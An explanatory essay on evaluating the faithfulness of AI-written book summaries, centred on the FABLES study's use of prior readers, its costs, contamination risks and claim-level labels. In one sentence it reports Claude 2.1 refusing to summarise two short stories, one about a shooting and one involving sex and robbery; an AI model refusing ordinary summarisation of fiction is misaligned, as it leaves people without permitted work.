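# Checking book-length summaries with people who have already read the book

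## Why a summary of a whole book is hard to check

Book-length summarization means condensing a novel, or another text of that size, into a few hundred words. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do this on request. It is hard to tell how accurate their summaries are, because anyone looking for mistakes has to know the book. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) got around this by hiring people who had already read recently published novels and having them judge machine-written summaries of those novels, one statement at a time.

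### What "faithful" means

A summary is faithful when the source text supports what is in it. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied this in one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. They counted anything in a summary that the article did not support as a hallucination, but allowed paraphrase and anything a reader could infer from the article. They treated factuality, or truth about the world, as a separate property. For example, one article covered the choice of a candidate for mayor of London without giving the year of the election. A model's summary added "2016", which was correct but had no basis in the article.

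The difference is clearer in fiction. An invented claim about an invented historical novel might read, "After the Great Fire of London in 1666, Anna sells her father's printing press to pay her brother's debts." In this research, a claim is a short statement taken from a summary and worded so that someone can judge it on its own, which is why it has "Anna" where the summary may have had "she". If the novelist moved the fire to 1667, the date in the claim is historically correct but wrong for the novel. Anna never existed, so her reason for selling the press can be checked only against the novel. If she sold it to buy a passage to Amsterdam, and her brother had no debts, the claim is unfaithful even though most of its words match the plot.

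Faithfulness is easy to confuse with coherence and coverage. A summary is coherent if it makes sense to a reader, and the sentence about Anna makes sense whichever motive the novelist gave her. Coverage is whether a summary includes what matters in the book. A summary could describe the sale of the press correctly, leave out that Anna started the fire, and still contain only faithful claims.

It is sometimes unclear whether a summary has added something to the book, as when the novelist writes only of "the year of the great fire" and the summary supplies 1666. Maynez and colleagues reported no consensus on whether summaries may include true background knowledge. They favoured allowing it, but more than 90% of what their models added from outside the article was wrong. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) treats such cases as a separate category. When the source did not directly support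 a sentence, the annotators (the people hired to label the text) then checked whether the source and a web search together supported it.

### Six hours of reading

The 26 novels in FABLES averaged 121,467 tokens, the words or fragments of words that language models process. By OpenAI's rule of thumb, a token is about three-quarters of an English word, so the average novel is roughly 91,000 words long. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies of reading speed and found that adults read English fiction at an average of 260 words a minute, with most between 200 and 320. At the average speed, a judge would spend just under six hours reading the average FABLES novel before checking any claims about it, and nearly twelve hours reading the longest. Most readers would need roughly five to seven and a half hours for the average novel.

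Researchers can pay annotators for the hours the work takes. *LongNovel* (2026), a test set for hallucinations in summaries of novels, used 16 annotators who specialised in Chinese language and literature, and gave them no strict time limits. Kim and colleagues ruled this approach out because they considered it infeasible, in money and in time, to have people read long books only to label summaries.

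Models can take in far more text at once than they could three years ago. A model's context window is all the text it can refer to while producing an answer. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares it to a working memory, separate from the text used in training. In 2023 the window of OpenAI's GPT-4 held about 8,000 tokens, or some 6,000 words. A model with a window that small could summarise a novel only in pieces, for instance by summarising chunks of the book and then combining the summaries, which is called hierarchical merging. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, from September 2026, lists a window of a million tokens, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000. Either window could hold seven FABLES novels of average length. Feeding one such novel to the model costs about $1.20 at Anthropic's listed price of $10 per million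 input tokens, but a human judge still needs six hours to read it.

A large context window doesn't make the judge unnecessary either. Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attention Flows* that the usual test of a long window is whether a model can find a detail planted in a long document. Strong models do this very well. To summarize a novel, however, a model has to connect events hundreds of pages apart and decide which of them matter.

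### Famous books

One way to find judges who know the book is to pick books that many people have read. Kryściński, Rajani and colleagues (2021) built *BookSum* from such books, pairing novels, plays and stories from Project Gutenberg, a free library of out-of-copyright works, with summaries people had written for online study guides. The collection covers 217 titles and has 405 pairs of a whole book and a summary. The average book is about 113,000 tokens long, and the average summary is about 1,167.

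Software can also compare a machine's summary with the human-written ones in study guides, so no judge needs to open the book. But the common scores for this count shared words, so they can miss important errors. If a summary gives Anna's motive as her brother's debts instead of the passage to Amsterdam, most of the words still match. Maynez and colleagues found that such scores tracked human judgements of faithfulness less well than automatic tests of whether the source implies the summary.

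The more serious problem with famous books is contamination. A model has seen the book, or writing about it, in training, and can therefore answer without using the text supplied. *Speak, Memory* (Kent Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 for this with short passages from 571 works of fiction. Each passage contained a single name, a character's, which the researchers blanked out and asked the model to supply. One of the researchers tried the task unaided and scored 0%, and guessing "Mary", the most common name in the set, every time scores 0.6%. GPT-4 supplied the right name for 98% of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% from the first Harry Potter novel and 61% from *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. OpenAI's models were also better at estimating the year of first publication and how much time passes in a scene for books they had memorised.

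The study guides had leaked into training data too. In *BooookScore*, Yapei Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the opening words of several BookSum summaries, and it completed them. Later commercial models have memorized a few famous books nearly word for word, but in *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) could extract little of most of the books they tried.

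A model may already know a famous book from its training, so a correct claim about *Huckleberry Finn* is no evidence that it got the claim from the 100,000-odd words in front of it. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 25 classics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 each wrote five summaries of a book from its title and author alone, and five more from the full text after being told to ignore anything they already knew. The same two models then compared the summaries in pairs and picked the more complete one, which gave each book a score from −25 (the full text always wins) to +25 (memory always wins). The full text won for most books, often by more than 20 points. But memory won most of the comparisons for *Ulysses*. It won nearly all of them for *The Count of Monte Cristo* with some combinations of writer and judge, which scored above +20, even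 though that was the longest book in the set at close to half a million words. The scores measure completeness, so they don't show which summaries contained more false statements. They do show that a model can write a competitive summary of a classic without the book in its context window.

Hicke and colleagues had nine models summarise 150 public-domain novels, with and without the text, and compared the results with the Wikipedia plot summaries. Word-for-word overlap was only slightly higher than between human summaries of two different novels, so the models were not reciting study guides. But a model can retain a plot without retaining anyone's sentences about it, and a check for copying will miss that.

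Many people have read famous books and can judge summaries of them, but tests on these books tend to overstate how well a model summarizes. A model that does well on Dickens may do much worse on a manuscript that nobody has written about, which is where a person most needs the summary.

### Judging the summary without the book

Yapei Chang and colleagues avoided contamination by buying 100 books published within the previous year, for which they could find no summaries online. The books averaged 190,000 tokens. The researchers had no annotators who had read them, so they measured coherence instead of faithfulness, because a person can judge coherence from the summary alone. Four annotators with proofreading experience read summaries by GPT-4, highlighted whatever confused them and wrote down the question it raised, such as who a "mysterious man" was. Each summary took about half an hour to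 annotate. The 1,193 resulting annotations fell into eight types of error, the most common being a missing detail about a character or an event.

The approach worked well for its purpose and was easy to automate. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to mark the same eight types of error. Annotators accepted 78.2% of its marks, compared with 79.7% of the marks that people had made. The resulting measure, BooookScore, is the share of sentences in a summary in which the model finds none of these errors.

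Chang and colleagues write that they did not directly evaluate faithfulness because the books are too long for existing methods. One of their examples shows the kind of error that can go unnoticed as a result. *A History of Burning* is a novel about several generations of an Indian family in Uganda, and one of its characters is named Hari. Claude 2, the model with the best coherence scores in the study, named the wrong woman as Hari's mother. Nothing in such a sentence would alert a proofreader to the mistake. GPT-4 got Hari's parentage right at one point in its summary and wrong at another, so an attentive proofreader could notice the contradiction but couldn't tell which version was correct. An error that fits with the rest of the summary is more dangerous, because even a careful reader who has only the summary can't detect it and has no reason to doubt it.

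### Judges who have already done the reading

The UMass Amherst NLP group, which produced both BooookScore and FABLES, describes the restriction to coherence as a major limitation of BooookScore and presents FABLES as the attempt to fill the gap. FABLES uses prior readers, meaning annotators who had read the book before anyone hired them to judge summaries of it. Some people read new novels for pleasure within months of publication, so they have already spent the six hours of reading when a researcher contacts them. The book has to be recent enough that models are unlikely to have trained on it, yet popular enough that someone suitable has finished it. Kim and colleagues met both conditions by recruiting annotators through a freelancing site, asking which books from 2023 or 2024 they had read, and buying electronic copies of those.

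Novels are useful for studying the supervision of AI systems because they make a common problem measurable. People increasingly have to judge a model's work when it is based on more material than they can go through themselves, such as a case file or a large body of code. In most such settings, nobody knows how many errors the supervisor misses, because nobody has the right answers to compare with. OpenAI took up book summaries in 2021 with this difficulty in mind. People who have already read a novel do have the answers, or something close to them, so researchers can compare a quicker check with these readers' judgements and count the errors it misses.

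FABLES (Faithfulness Annotations for Book-Length Summarization) is the first large collection of such judgements. Five models from early 2024 each summarised the 26 novels, producing 130 summaries, which GPT-4 broke into 3,158 claims. Fourteen native English speakers checked the claims about books they had already read. They labelled each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and gave reasons and quotations where they could. They had the full text open, so they did not have to rely on memory for details, and they knew where to look because they had read the book. They also commented on each summary as a whole, including what it left out. The annotation cost about $5,200.

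The labels are still useful as a record of how those five models did, but the choice of books is now dated. Anthropic lists June 2026 as the end of Claude Fable 5.1's training data, and OpenAI lists April 30, 2026 as the cutoff for GPT-6 Astra. A novel from 2023 came out well before both cutoffs, and reviews and plot summaries have had years to accumulate online. Repeating the exercise on current models would require newer books and new people who have already read them.

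## Finding people who have read the book, and what they cost

Researchers can get a judge who knows a book by paying someone to read it, by asking its author, or by finding someone who has already read it. The choice affects what each judgement costs and which books a study can use.

Some studies use judges who have not read the whole book. In *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), a study of machine-written books, university volunteers rated five randomly chosen passages from each of ten books and then answered five questions about the book overall. The books averaged 49,000 words, and the researchers acknowledge that this length can make the story hard for annotators to follow. Sampling may be good enough for judging style, but it is no use for judging faithfulness. Someone who has read five passages of the novel about Anna may not know that she sold the printing press, let alone why.

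### Paying people to read

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise books by hierarchical merging. People guided the training by writing example summaries and choosing between the model's attempts. The project was designed so that they never had to read the book, only one passage or one batch of lower-level summaries at a time. To judge the finished summaries, however, the researchers needed people who had read the whole book.

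"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a site where readers rate and review books, all of them too new to be in GPT-3's training data. Two paid annotators read each book and wrote a summary of it. They then rated the machine's summaries, and each other's, on a scale from 1 to 7. The best model's summaries got a 6 more than 5% of the time and a 5 more than 15% of the time, but on average the machine summaries were rated well below the human ones. The two readers of a book agreed nearly 80% of the time about the relative quality of the machine summaries.

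The readers caught errors that nobody could have found from the summaries alone. Their most common complaint was that the model mixed up characters and credited one with another's actions. One book on the list, *The Ballad of Songbirds and Snakes*, is a prequel to the *Hunger Games* trilogy, and a reader caught the model including trilogy characters who don't appear in it. So choosing a new book doesn't rule out contamination if the book belongs to an older series. FABLES has the same weakness with at least one book, Hannah Grace's *Wildfire*, which is the second in its series.

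These ratings can't be turned into an error rate. The main score was for overall quality, which mixes accuracy with coverage and coherence. The annotators also rated accuracy separately, but a score of 4 out of 7 doesn't show which sentences are wrong.

Reading a book took these annotators more than 12 hours on average, and writing the summary took another hour or more. Reading each of 40 books twice takes at least 960 hours. However, each reader then judged many summaries. For Barack Obama's *A Promised Land*, the larger of the two model sizes alone produced 15 summaries. At 12 hours a book, that is less than an hour of reading per summary.

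### Asking the author

For *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had nine writers judge summaries of their own unpublished short stories. They found the writers through mailing lists for creative-writing programmes, posts on X and direct emails. Eight had a writing degree, and seven had published before. Each writer could submit up to five stories, and the final set had 25. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 summarised them, although Claude refused two, one about a shooting and one involving sex and robbery. The longest story was under 9,900 tokens, less than a tenth the length of the average FABLES book.

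The writers scored each summary from 1 to 4 for faithfulness, coverage, coherence and analysis. All three models did worst on faithfulness, for which the writers gave full marks to 44% of GPT-4's summaries, 30% of Claude's and 8% of Llama's. Seven of the nine writers also marked individual errors in the summaries. They found 104 faithfulness errors, 62 of them about what a character did or felt. For example, one summary described a character's relationship with their mother as difficult, but in the story the two are close, and the difficulty is that the mother has nearly died of cancer.

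Authors know their stories better than any reader, but that knowledge can mislead them when they check a summary. In one story, the line "The cold settled into me" implies that the narrator dies at the summit. A summary said that the narrator decided to stay there, and the writer marked this as an error. The writer knew what the line was supposed to mean, but a careful reader might have been less sure. Faithfulness depends on what the text supports, and an author can easily read into the text something that only the author knows. A reader, however, may miss a hint that is on the page.

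Unpublished stories are the best protection against contamination. Subbiah and colleagues tested their 25 stories for it by measuring perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. A small Llama model had a perplexity of 1.3 on the opening chapter of *Pride and Prejudice*, which was in its training data, and between 9.2 and 21.6 on the stories. FABLES instead relies on publication dates to avoid contamination.

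The writers were also faster, needing 5 to 10 minutes per story, while the researchers needed 60 to 90 minutes to read a story and review its summaries. The writers received $50 per story, or $1,250 in total, and the error marking cost another $1,150. That comes to about $33 a summary, not much less than the $40 that FABLES paid for each summary of an entire book. Since the ratings took only minutes, most of the $50 was presumably for access to the story.

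Subbiah and colleagues checked whether a model could have done the writers' job. Claude gave a perfect faithfulness score to 85% of the summaries, while the writers gave one to 27%, and its scores did not correlate with theirs. GPT-4's scores correlated weakly with the writers' (0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement). An automatic checker that followed the FABLES method gave all three models the same average score, 0.99 out of 1, although the writers saw a large gap between Llama and the other two.

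This would be hard to do with novels. Subbiah and colleagues point out that a writer has a limited number of good stories that are finished but unpublished, and that not every writer is willing to run them through an AI company's systems. Finished, unpublished novels must be even scarcer.

### Finding prior readers

Kim and colleagues recruited readers on the freelancing site Upwork and then bought whatever recent books those readers had already read, whereas most studies choose their texts before looking for annotators. Their 14 readers covered 26 books.

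The readers' tastes therefore decided which books went into FABLES. Going by the paper's genre labels, 12 of the 26 books are romances of some kind, and the remaining fantasy novels and the thrillers bring the count to 22. Women wrote 24 of the books, all except John Marrs's *The Marriage Act* and David Grann's *The Wager*. The books range in length from just under 50,000 tokens, for Tessa Bailey's *Same Time Next Year*, to about 244,000, for Rebecca Yarros's *Fourth Wing*.

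Three of the books don't fit the paper's description of the set as fiction from 2023 or 2024. *The Wager* is non-fiction, so a model may know about the events from other accounts. Elsie Silver's *Flawless* came out in June 2022, and Meg Mason's *Sorrow and Bliss* in September 2020, more than three years before the models wrote their summaries in February 2024. That makes contamination more likely for both. Three books out of 26 are unlikely to change the overall results, but anyone reusing the labels could reasonably leave them out.

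The narrow range of genres is a bigger limitation. Romance plots are largely predictable, so a model that claims the couple end up together will often be right even if it lost track of the story halfway through. Other genres may be harder or easier. The 2020 list that Wu and colleagues used included six works of non-fiction, all among the 11 books whose machine summaries got the highest ratings. FABLES has only one work of non-fiction, so its scores mainly apply to popular commercial fiction in English and provide little evidence about histories, biographies or experimental novels.

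Recruiting this way also makes it hard to get a second opinion. Kim and colleagues found a second reader for only two of the 26 books. They said they didn't go further because finding several people who had read the same book was difficult and expensive.

### Taking the readers' word for it

The readers themselves reported which books they had read, and anyone who wanted the work had a reason to claim they had read a book. Kim and colleagues told readers to make sure they had read the whole book closely before starting, and said they should not need to reread it to judge most of the claims.

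A freelancer who hadn't read the book could still have checked many claims, because the annotation screen showed the full text and had a keyword search. Searching for "press" is enough to check whether Anna sold the printing press. Search is much less useful for checking a claim about something that never happens. If a summary wrongly says that Anna confesses to her brother, a search for "brother" might return two hundred passages, none of which settles the matter, while someone who has read the book knows straight away that the claim is false.

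Some of the readers' comments suggest that they knew the books. One wrote that they could tell "right away" whether an abstract claim was true but struggled to find a quotation to prove it. Someone relying on the search box would be more likely to have the opposite problem. The readers also gave quotations for all but 107 of the 3,158 claims. This is decent evidence of good faith, but it doesn't show whether a particular person finished a particular book.

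A test would not be hard to add. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) hid questions with known answers in the crowdsourced part of its evaluation. These made up 5 to 10% of each batch of tasks, and the researchers rejected any batch in which a worker failed them. For a novel, a researcher could write ten questions about minor scenes and ask them before giving the reader access to the text.

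Even an honest reader may have read quickly. *The Myth of Normal Reading* points out that people read differently depending on their purpose, and that reading for pleasure is not like reading a physics textbook. FABLES readers had finished their books before they knew anyone would ask about the plot. Someone who skims a fantasy novel's battle scenes has still read the novel in the ordinary sense, but may be a poor judge of who killed whom.

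Readers may also forget details. Someone who read Laura Wood's *Agency for Scandal* when it came out in January 2023 would have been recalling it more than a year later. Having the full text makes up for much of this, but only when readers realise they need to look something up. They are most likely to miss a claim that is slightly wrong but matches a vague memory, because nothing prompts them to check it. If this happened often, FABLES would understate the number of errors. The readers do seem to have looked things up a good deal, since they spent more than five minutes on the average claim.

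### What FABLES cost

Each reader got $200 a book for judging all five summaries, which took about 11 hours. That is $40 a summary and about $18 an hour. The five summaries of a book contained around 121 claims in total, so each claim cost about $1.65 to judge.

Hourly pay varied widely because everyone received the same fee, while the standard deviation of the time was more than six hours. A reader who finished in 5 hours earned $40 an hour, and one who needed 17 earned less than $12. A flat fee rewards hurrying, although having to supply quotations limits this. The average wage was at the low end for work of this kind. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework* paid $30 an hour, plus bonuses, to three postgraduate students who checked its automatic pipeline. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) recruited readers of novels in the same way as FABLES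 and paid them roughly $18 to $30.

Generating the 130 summaries cost about $288, including $169 for GPT-4 and less than $3 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Splitting the summaries into claims cost another $8, so readers made up about 95% of the bill. The usual total of $5,200 is 26 payments of $200, so it appears to leave out the electronic books, the second readers and the researchers' own time.

Kim and colleagues published the summaries and claims along with the readers' labels, reasons and quotations, so other researchers don't have to pay for them again. They couldn't publish the books, which are under copyright, so anyone who wants to recheck a label has to buy the book.

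### What prior reading saved

Kim and colleagues dismissed paid reading as infeasible. The rough estimate below of what it would have cost uses their rate of pay but is not their own.

OpenAI's rule of thumb for converting tokens to words gave just under six hours of reading for the average FABLES book. We can get a closer estimate from the 67 novels that Karpinska and colleagues used, which averaged 127,324 tokens, or 98,587 words. At that ratio, the average FABLES book has about 94,000 words, which takes six hours to read at Brysbaert's 260 words a minute. A later experiment, *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate*, measured 252 words a minute, which adds about ten minutes. At $18 an hour, six hours of reading costs about $110 a book.

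Six hours may be too low. OpenAI's annotators took 12, and theirs is the only recorded time here for reading whole books. At 260 words a minute, a person could read 187,000 words in that time. Some books on the 2020 list are very long, which may explain part of the difference. The annotators also knew they would have to write a summary, so they may have read more slowly or taken notes. Brysbaert describes an older theory by the reading researcher Carver, who put reading to pass a test at 200 words a minute, but finds no evidence that readers switch between fixed speeds. Even at 200, the average FABLES book would take less than eight hours. It seems safest to use six hours as the low estimate and 12 as the high one, which puts the reading at between $110 and $220 a book.

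How much this matters depends on how many summaries the reader judges afterwards. The table assumes that judging a summary always costs $40.

| Summaries judged per book | Prior reader | Paid to read for 6 hours | Paid to read for 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | $150 | $260 |
| 5 (as in FABLES) | $40 | $62 | $84 |
| 15 | $40 | $47 | $55 |

With five summaries a book, six hours of paid reading would have raised the bill by about half, from $5,200 to roughly $8,100, and 12 hours would have doubled it to about $10,900. For a single summary, even six hours would nearly quadruple the cost. The $40 may be slightly too high for paid readers, because someone who finished the book yesterday has less to look up than someone who finished it months ago.

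Given these numbers, "infeasible" is too strong a word for a study of this size. An extra $2,900 to $5,700 is a significant expense for a university group, but Karpinska and colleagues spent about $8,000 just on running commercial models over their books. The reading time is also manageable, at 11 to 22 hours each for 14 people. OpenAI had already paid for 80 readings of whole books three years earlier, and LongNovel has since paid specialists to check summaries of Chinese novels.

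Kim and colleagues' argument is much stronger for studies with many books and few summaries of each. Such studies have a statistical advantage, because five summaries of the same novel are all affected by how confusing that novel is. With 130 different books and one summary of each, the judging would still cost $5,200. The reading would add at least $14,300, and perhaps twice that. Using people who had already read the books would save most of the budget, if researchers could find enough of them.

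If the researchers had paid people to read the books, they could also have chosen the titles themselves, with more non-fiction and nothing from before 2023. They would have known when each person finished the book, and could have assigned two people to every title. The same readers could then have judged the next model's summaries without being paid to read the books again, at least until they forgot the details.

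## From a summary to a list of labelled claims

In FABLES, a model summarised each book and GPT-4 split the summary into claims before a reader saw anything. Both steps affect what the labels mean. The example here is Rebecca Ross's *Divine Rivals*, one of the 26 books, a fantasy romance about Iris Winnow, a journalist whose brother Forest has gone to fight in a war between two gods. She writes letters on an enchanted typewriter, and a stranger called Carver answers them. Carver turns out to be Roman Kitt, her rival at the newspaper.

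### Summarising the book in pieces

Kim and colleagues converted the electronic book to plain text, keeping the acknowledgements and other pages around the story. They then used hierarchical merging, in a version that Chang and colleagues had reduced to a few prompts and that needs no special training. It has three steps:

1. A program cuts the book into chunks that end at the end of a sentence, and the model summarises each chunk separately.
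2. The model merges neighbouring summaries, working through the book in order. From the second merge on, it also sees the merged summary that came just before.
3. The model merges the results in the same way, level by level, until one summary of the whole book is left.

Each merge, including the summary the model writes, has to fit in the context window. If the window holds W tokens and a summary at that level may run to G tokens, the prompt, the summaries to merge and the earlier context must together take up less than W − G tokens.

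Chunk size varied across the five models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Mixtral, an openly released model, were given chunks of 2,048 tokens, although GPT-4 and Mixtral could take several times as much. GPT-4 Turbo was given chunks of 100,000 tokens and Claude 3 Opus 180,000. *Divine Rivals* is 137,616 tokens long, so the three models with small chunks each had about 70 to summarise. Kim and colleagues describe merging the summaries in pairs, which would take seven rounds. There were probably fewer, because they ran Chang and colleagues' code, which merges as many neighbouring summaries as will fit. GPT-4 Turbo needed two chunks and one merge, and Opus should have been able to fit the whole novel in one chunk.

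Small chunks make some mistakes more likely. A chunk from the middle of *Divine Rivals* might include a letter from Carver but nothing that identifies him. The model can then identify him only during a merge, and by then an earlier summary may have dropped the clue.

The main alternative is incremental updating, in which the model reads the book chunk by chunk and revises one running summary. Chang and colleagues found that, for GPT-4 with small chunks, 82.5% of sentences in these summaries were free of coherence errors, compared with 89.1% with hierarchical merging. But across 100 pairs of summaries, their annotators preferred the incremental one for its level of detail 83 times and the merged one 11 times. Kim and colleagues chose merging for its coherence, so the FABLES summaries may well be less detailed than the same models could have produced.

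The FABLES labels also can't show where in the process an error arose, because the original code did not save the intermediate summaries. *VeriTrail* (2025), a study of how to trace such errors, had two of the same models summarise 22 of the books again in 2,048-token chunks and saved the output of every step.

### Splitting the summary into claims

Kim and colleagues told GPT-4 to break each finished summary into "atomic claims" of at most two sentences. Each claim had to make sense on its own and, where possible, include the relevant time, place and cause. GPT-4 split the five summaries of *Divine Rivals* into 21 to 24 claims each.

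The researchers then checked 100 randomly chosen claims and traced every one to its summary, with nothing added or wrong. They report this as 100% precision. With a sample of 100, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, or some 95 claims in the full set.

They also looked for content that GPT-4 had left out. In 20 summaries (371 sentences), about 14 sentences (3.8%) had no matching claim. Twelve of these were generic, such as "The narrative unfolds with intrigue, danger, and treacherous encounters", and the other two contained minor details. GPT-4 had also dropped a few clauses, but no readers complained about any of the gaps in their comments.

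The table compares parts of three *Divine Rivals* summaries with the claims GPT-4 made from them.

| Summary by | Wording in the summary | Claim given to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | "befriends fellow correspondent Attie" | "Iris Winnow befriends fellow correspondent Attie in Avalon Bluff." |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | "their interactions reveal deeper emotions and motivations" | "Iris and Roman's interactions during the war reveal deeper emotions and motivations." |
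| GPT-3.5 Turbo (same sentence) | "leading to a fateful meeting at a high-end restaurant" | "Iris and Roman have a significant meeting at a high-end restaurant." |
| Mixtral | "prepares for an impending battle against an unknown enemy" | "The town of Avalon Bluff is preparing for a battle against an unknown enemy." |
| Mixtral (same sentence) | "Dacre, the god of the Underlings" | "Dacre, the god of the Underlings." |

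The claim about Attie is the kind the researchers wanted. GPT-4 took Iris's full name and the place from elsewhere in the summary and added them to the claim, so a reader can check it on its own.

GPT-4 dropped the words "leading to" when it split GPT-3.5 Turbo's sentence into two claims. If Iris and Roman had their dinner before either of them went to the war, the sentence in the summary would be wrong, but both claims could still be right. GPT-4 listed the claims in the order of the summary, so a reader might notice that the dinner comes too late. But there is no claim about the order for the reader to mark as false.

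Splitting damaged Mixtral's sentence more. In the summary, Dacre is the unknown enemy. After the split, one claim leaves the enemy unknown and the other isn't a statement that can be true or false. Two claims from GPT-4 Turbo's summary begin with "This revelation" and "Their relationship", so they make sense only when read with the claims before them.

Some changes are harder to spot. Opus wrote that Iris becomes a war correspondent to find her brother, but the claim is only that she does so after months without news of him. In GPT-4's summary, Iris writes letters meant for Forest, and Roman receives them, but one of the resulting claims is that she uses the typewriter to send letters to Roman. Someone who knew the book might mark that claim as partly wrong, even though the summary was clear about whom the letters were meant for.

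So a claim can pass the researchers' precision check and still be hard to judge on its own. Most of these slips would probably not change a label, but anyone relying on an individual label should look up the original sentence in the published data.

### Why the readers judged claims

Having readers score each summary as a whole would have been simpler, and most researchers who used human judges did this. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) found that, of 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more, 119 had no human evaluation of summaries that long. Of the 44 papers with some human evaluation, 37 had people judge a whole summary at once and only six used smaller units.

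Krishna and colleagues compared the two approaches on 120 summaries, some of science-fiction stories and some of biomedical papers. Three people scored each summary as a whole. Three people also judged it piece by piece, after the researchers had cut its sentences at conjunctions and punctuation into units about the size of a clause. Each unit got a 1 if it was faithful and a 0 if it was not, and the score of the summary was the average:

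score = (number of faithful units) / (number of units)

For the stories, the standard deviation between annotators fell from 18.5 points out of 100 to 6.8, and for the biomedical papers it fell from 11.8 to 7.3. Both methods ranked the summarisers in the same order, so the main benefit was more confidence in the ranking from the same number of summaries. Part of the improvement comes from averaging many yes-or-no answers, which smooths out individual quirks. In a smaller test with planted errors, the annotators judged 93% of the units correctly, which suggests that they were mostly right, something agreement alone can't prove.

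That test also supports using people who have already read the book. Krishna and colleagues highlighted the source sentences most relevant to each unit to try to save annotators work. Accuracy did not improve, even when the researchers picked the sentences by hand. Nearly all of the five annotators they questioned afterwards said they had needed to read the whole document, and the documents were only about 5,000 words long.

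Judging a random half of the units ranked summaries nearly the same as judging all of them, with a correlation of 0.78 to 0.89, although the spread between annotators rose by 30 to 40%. On that evidence, Kim and colleagues could have halved their readers' work and still ranked the models, but they would have collected far fewer examples of errors. Krishna and colleagues warn that judging only part of a summary may miss problems when errors are rare, and the best summariser in FABLES made about one unfaithful claim for every two books.

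*LongEval* split the summary into pieces but kept its wording, whereas *FABLES* used GPT-4 to rewrite it as claims. Rewriting makes the claims easier to read in isolation, but it also causes the distortions described above.

### What the reader did

The reader's screen showed the list of claims on the left and the searchable novel on the right. Clicking a claim opened a window with the four labels. "Unfaithful" was for claims that misrepresent the book, "partial support" for claims the book only partly supports, and "can't verify" for claims the reader could neither confirm nor refute.

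The same window had space for quotations and a reason, though readers gave reasons for only about half of the claims. For example, one claim from Mixtral's summary was that Roman's father is pressing him to join the family business. The reader marked it unfaithful and explained that the father bribes people so that Roman can have his dream job.

Readers had to end each list with a comment covering omissions, emphasis and order. Each list took them roughly 1.5 to 2.5 hours, and they received the five lists for a book in random order.

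Readers judged these lists rather than the original summaries, so a comment that a summary is repetitive or jumps around may partly reflect how GPT-4 split it. An error that appears in two claims also counts twice. *VeriTrail* avoided this double counting by removing redundant claims by hand.

The labels "unfaithful" and "can't verify" overlap. The sample entry that Kim and colleagues published with their data contains the claim that *Wildfire* is the first book in its series. The reader marked the claim unfaithful because *Wildfire* is the second, but noted that the book itself doesn't mention this. Another reader could reasonably have chosen "can't verify" for that reason.

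### How the five models did

Across all five models, readers labelled 2,422 claims faithful (76.7%), 417 partly supported (13.2%), 248 unfaithful (7.9%) and 71 impossible to verify (2.2%). The failure rate depends on how partly supported and unverifiable claims are counted. *Averaging Bias* (2026) includes a model prompt with instructions to reject a sentence if any fact in it lacks support, or when in doubt. Under a rule like that, the failure rate in FABLES would be 23.3%.

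| Model | Chunk size (tokens) | Faithful | Partial support | Unfaithful | Can't verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% | 2.7% |

Opus is well ahead whichever way the claims are counted. The rest of the ranking is less certain. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo are level on faithful claims, but GPT-4 has clearly fewer unfaithful ones. Mixtral is nearly three points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo on faithful claims, but that gap could easily be due to chance. Mixtral moves slightly ahead if partially supported claims count as faithful.

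The percentages for Opus leave out two books, *Same Time Next Year* and *The Guest*, because the model failed to merge their summaries. For *The Guest*, it had one summary of the story and another that described its chunk as only a table of contents or similar material. Opus replied that the two did not seem to belong to the same story and asked for better summaries. The rest of the pipeline processed this reply as a summary, and the reader complained that most of the claims had nothing to do with the book.

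Kim and colleagues excluded the two failed summaries from the percentages but included them in the raw label counts, so the two sets of figures for Opus don't match. The raw counts give Opus 594 claims, 23 of them unfaithful. The published percentages fit only a total of 571 claims, 12 of them unfaithful, so the two failed summaries must account for the other 11. Including those summaries would lower Opus's faithful share from 90.9% to 88.9%. It is unclear why either summary required merging, since both books are under 90,000 tokens and should have fitted in one chunk.

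The model and the chunk size changed together, so the table can't show whether Opus won because it could read nearly every book whole. GPT-4 Turbo also had large chunks, and did no better than GPT-4 with chunks a fiftieth of the size. Measuring the effect of chunk size would require running the same model with both sizes. Chang and colleagues did this for coherence with Claude 2. With hierarchical merging, it scored 91.1 with chunks of 2,048 tokens and 90.3 with chunks of 88,000. This is a reason to doubt that larger chunks help much with merging, but they may affect faithfulness differently.

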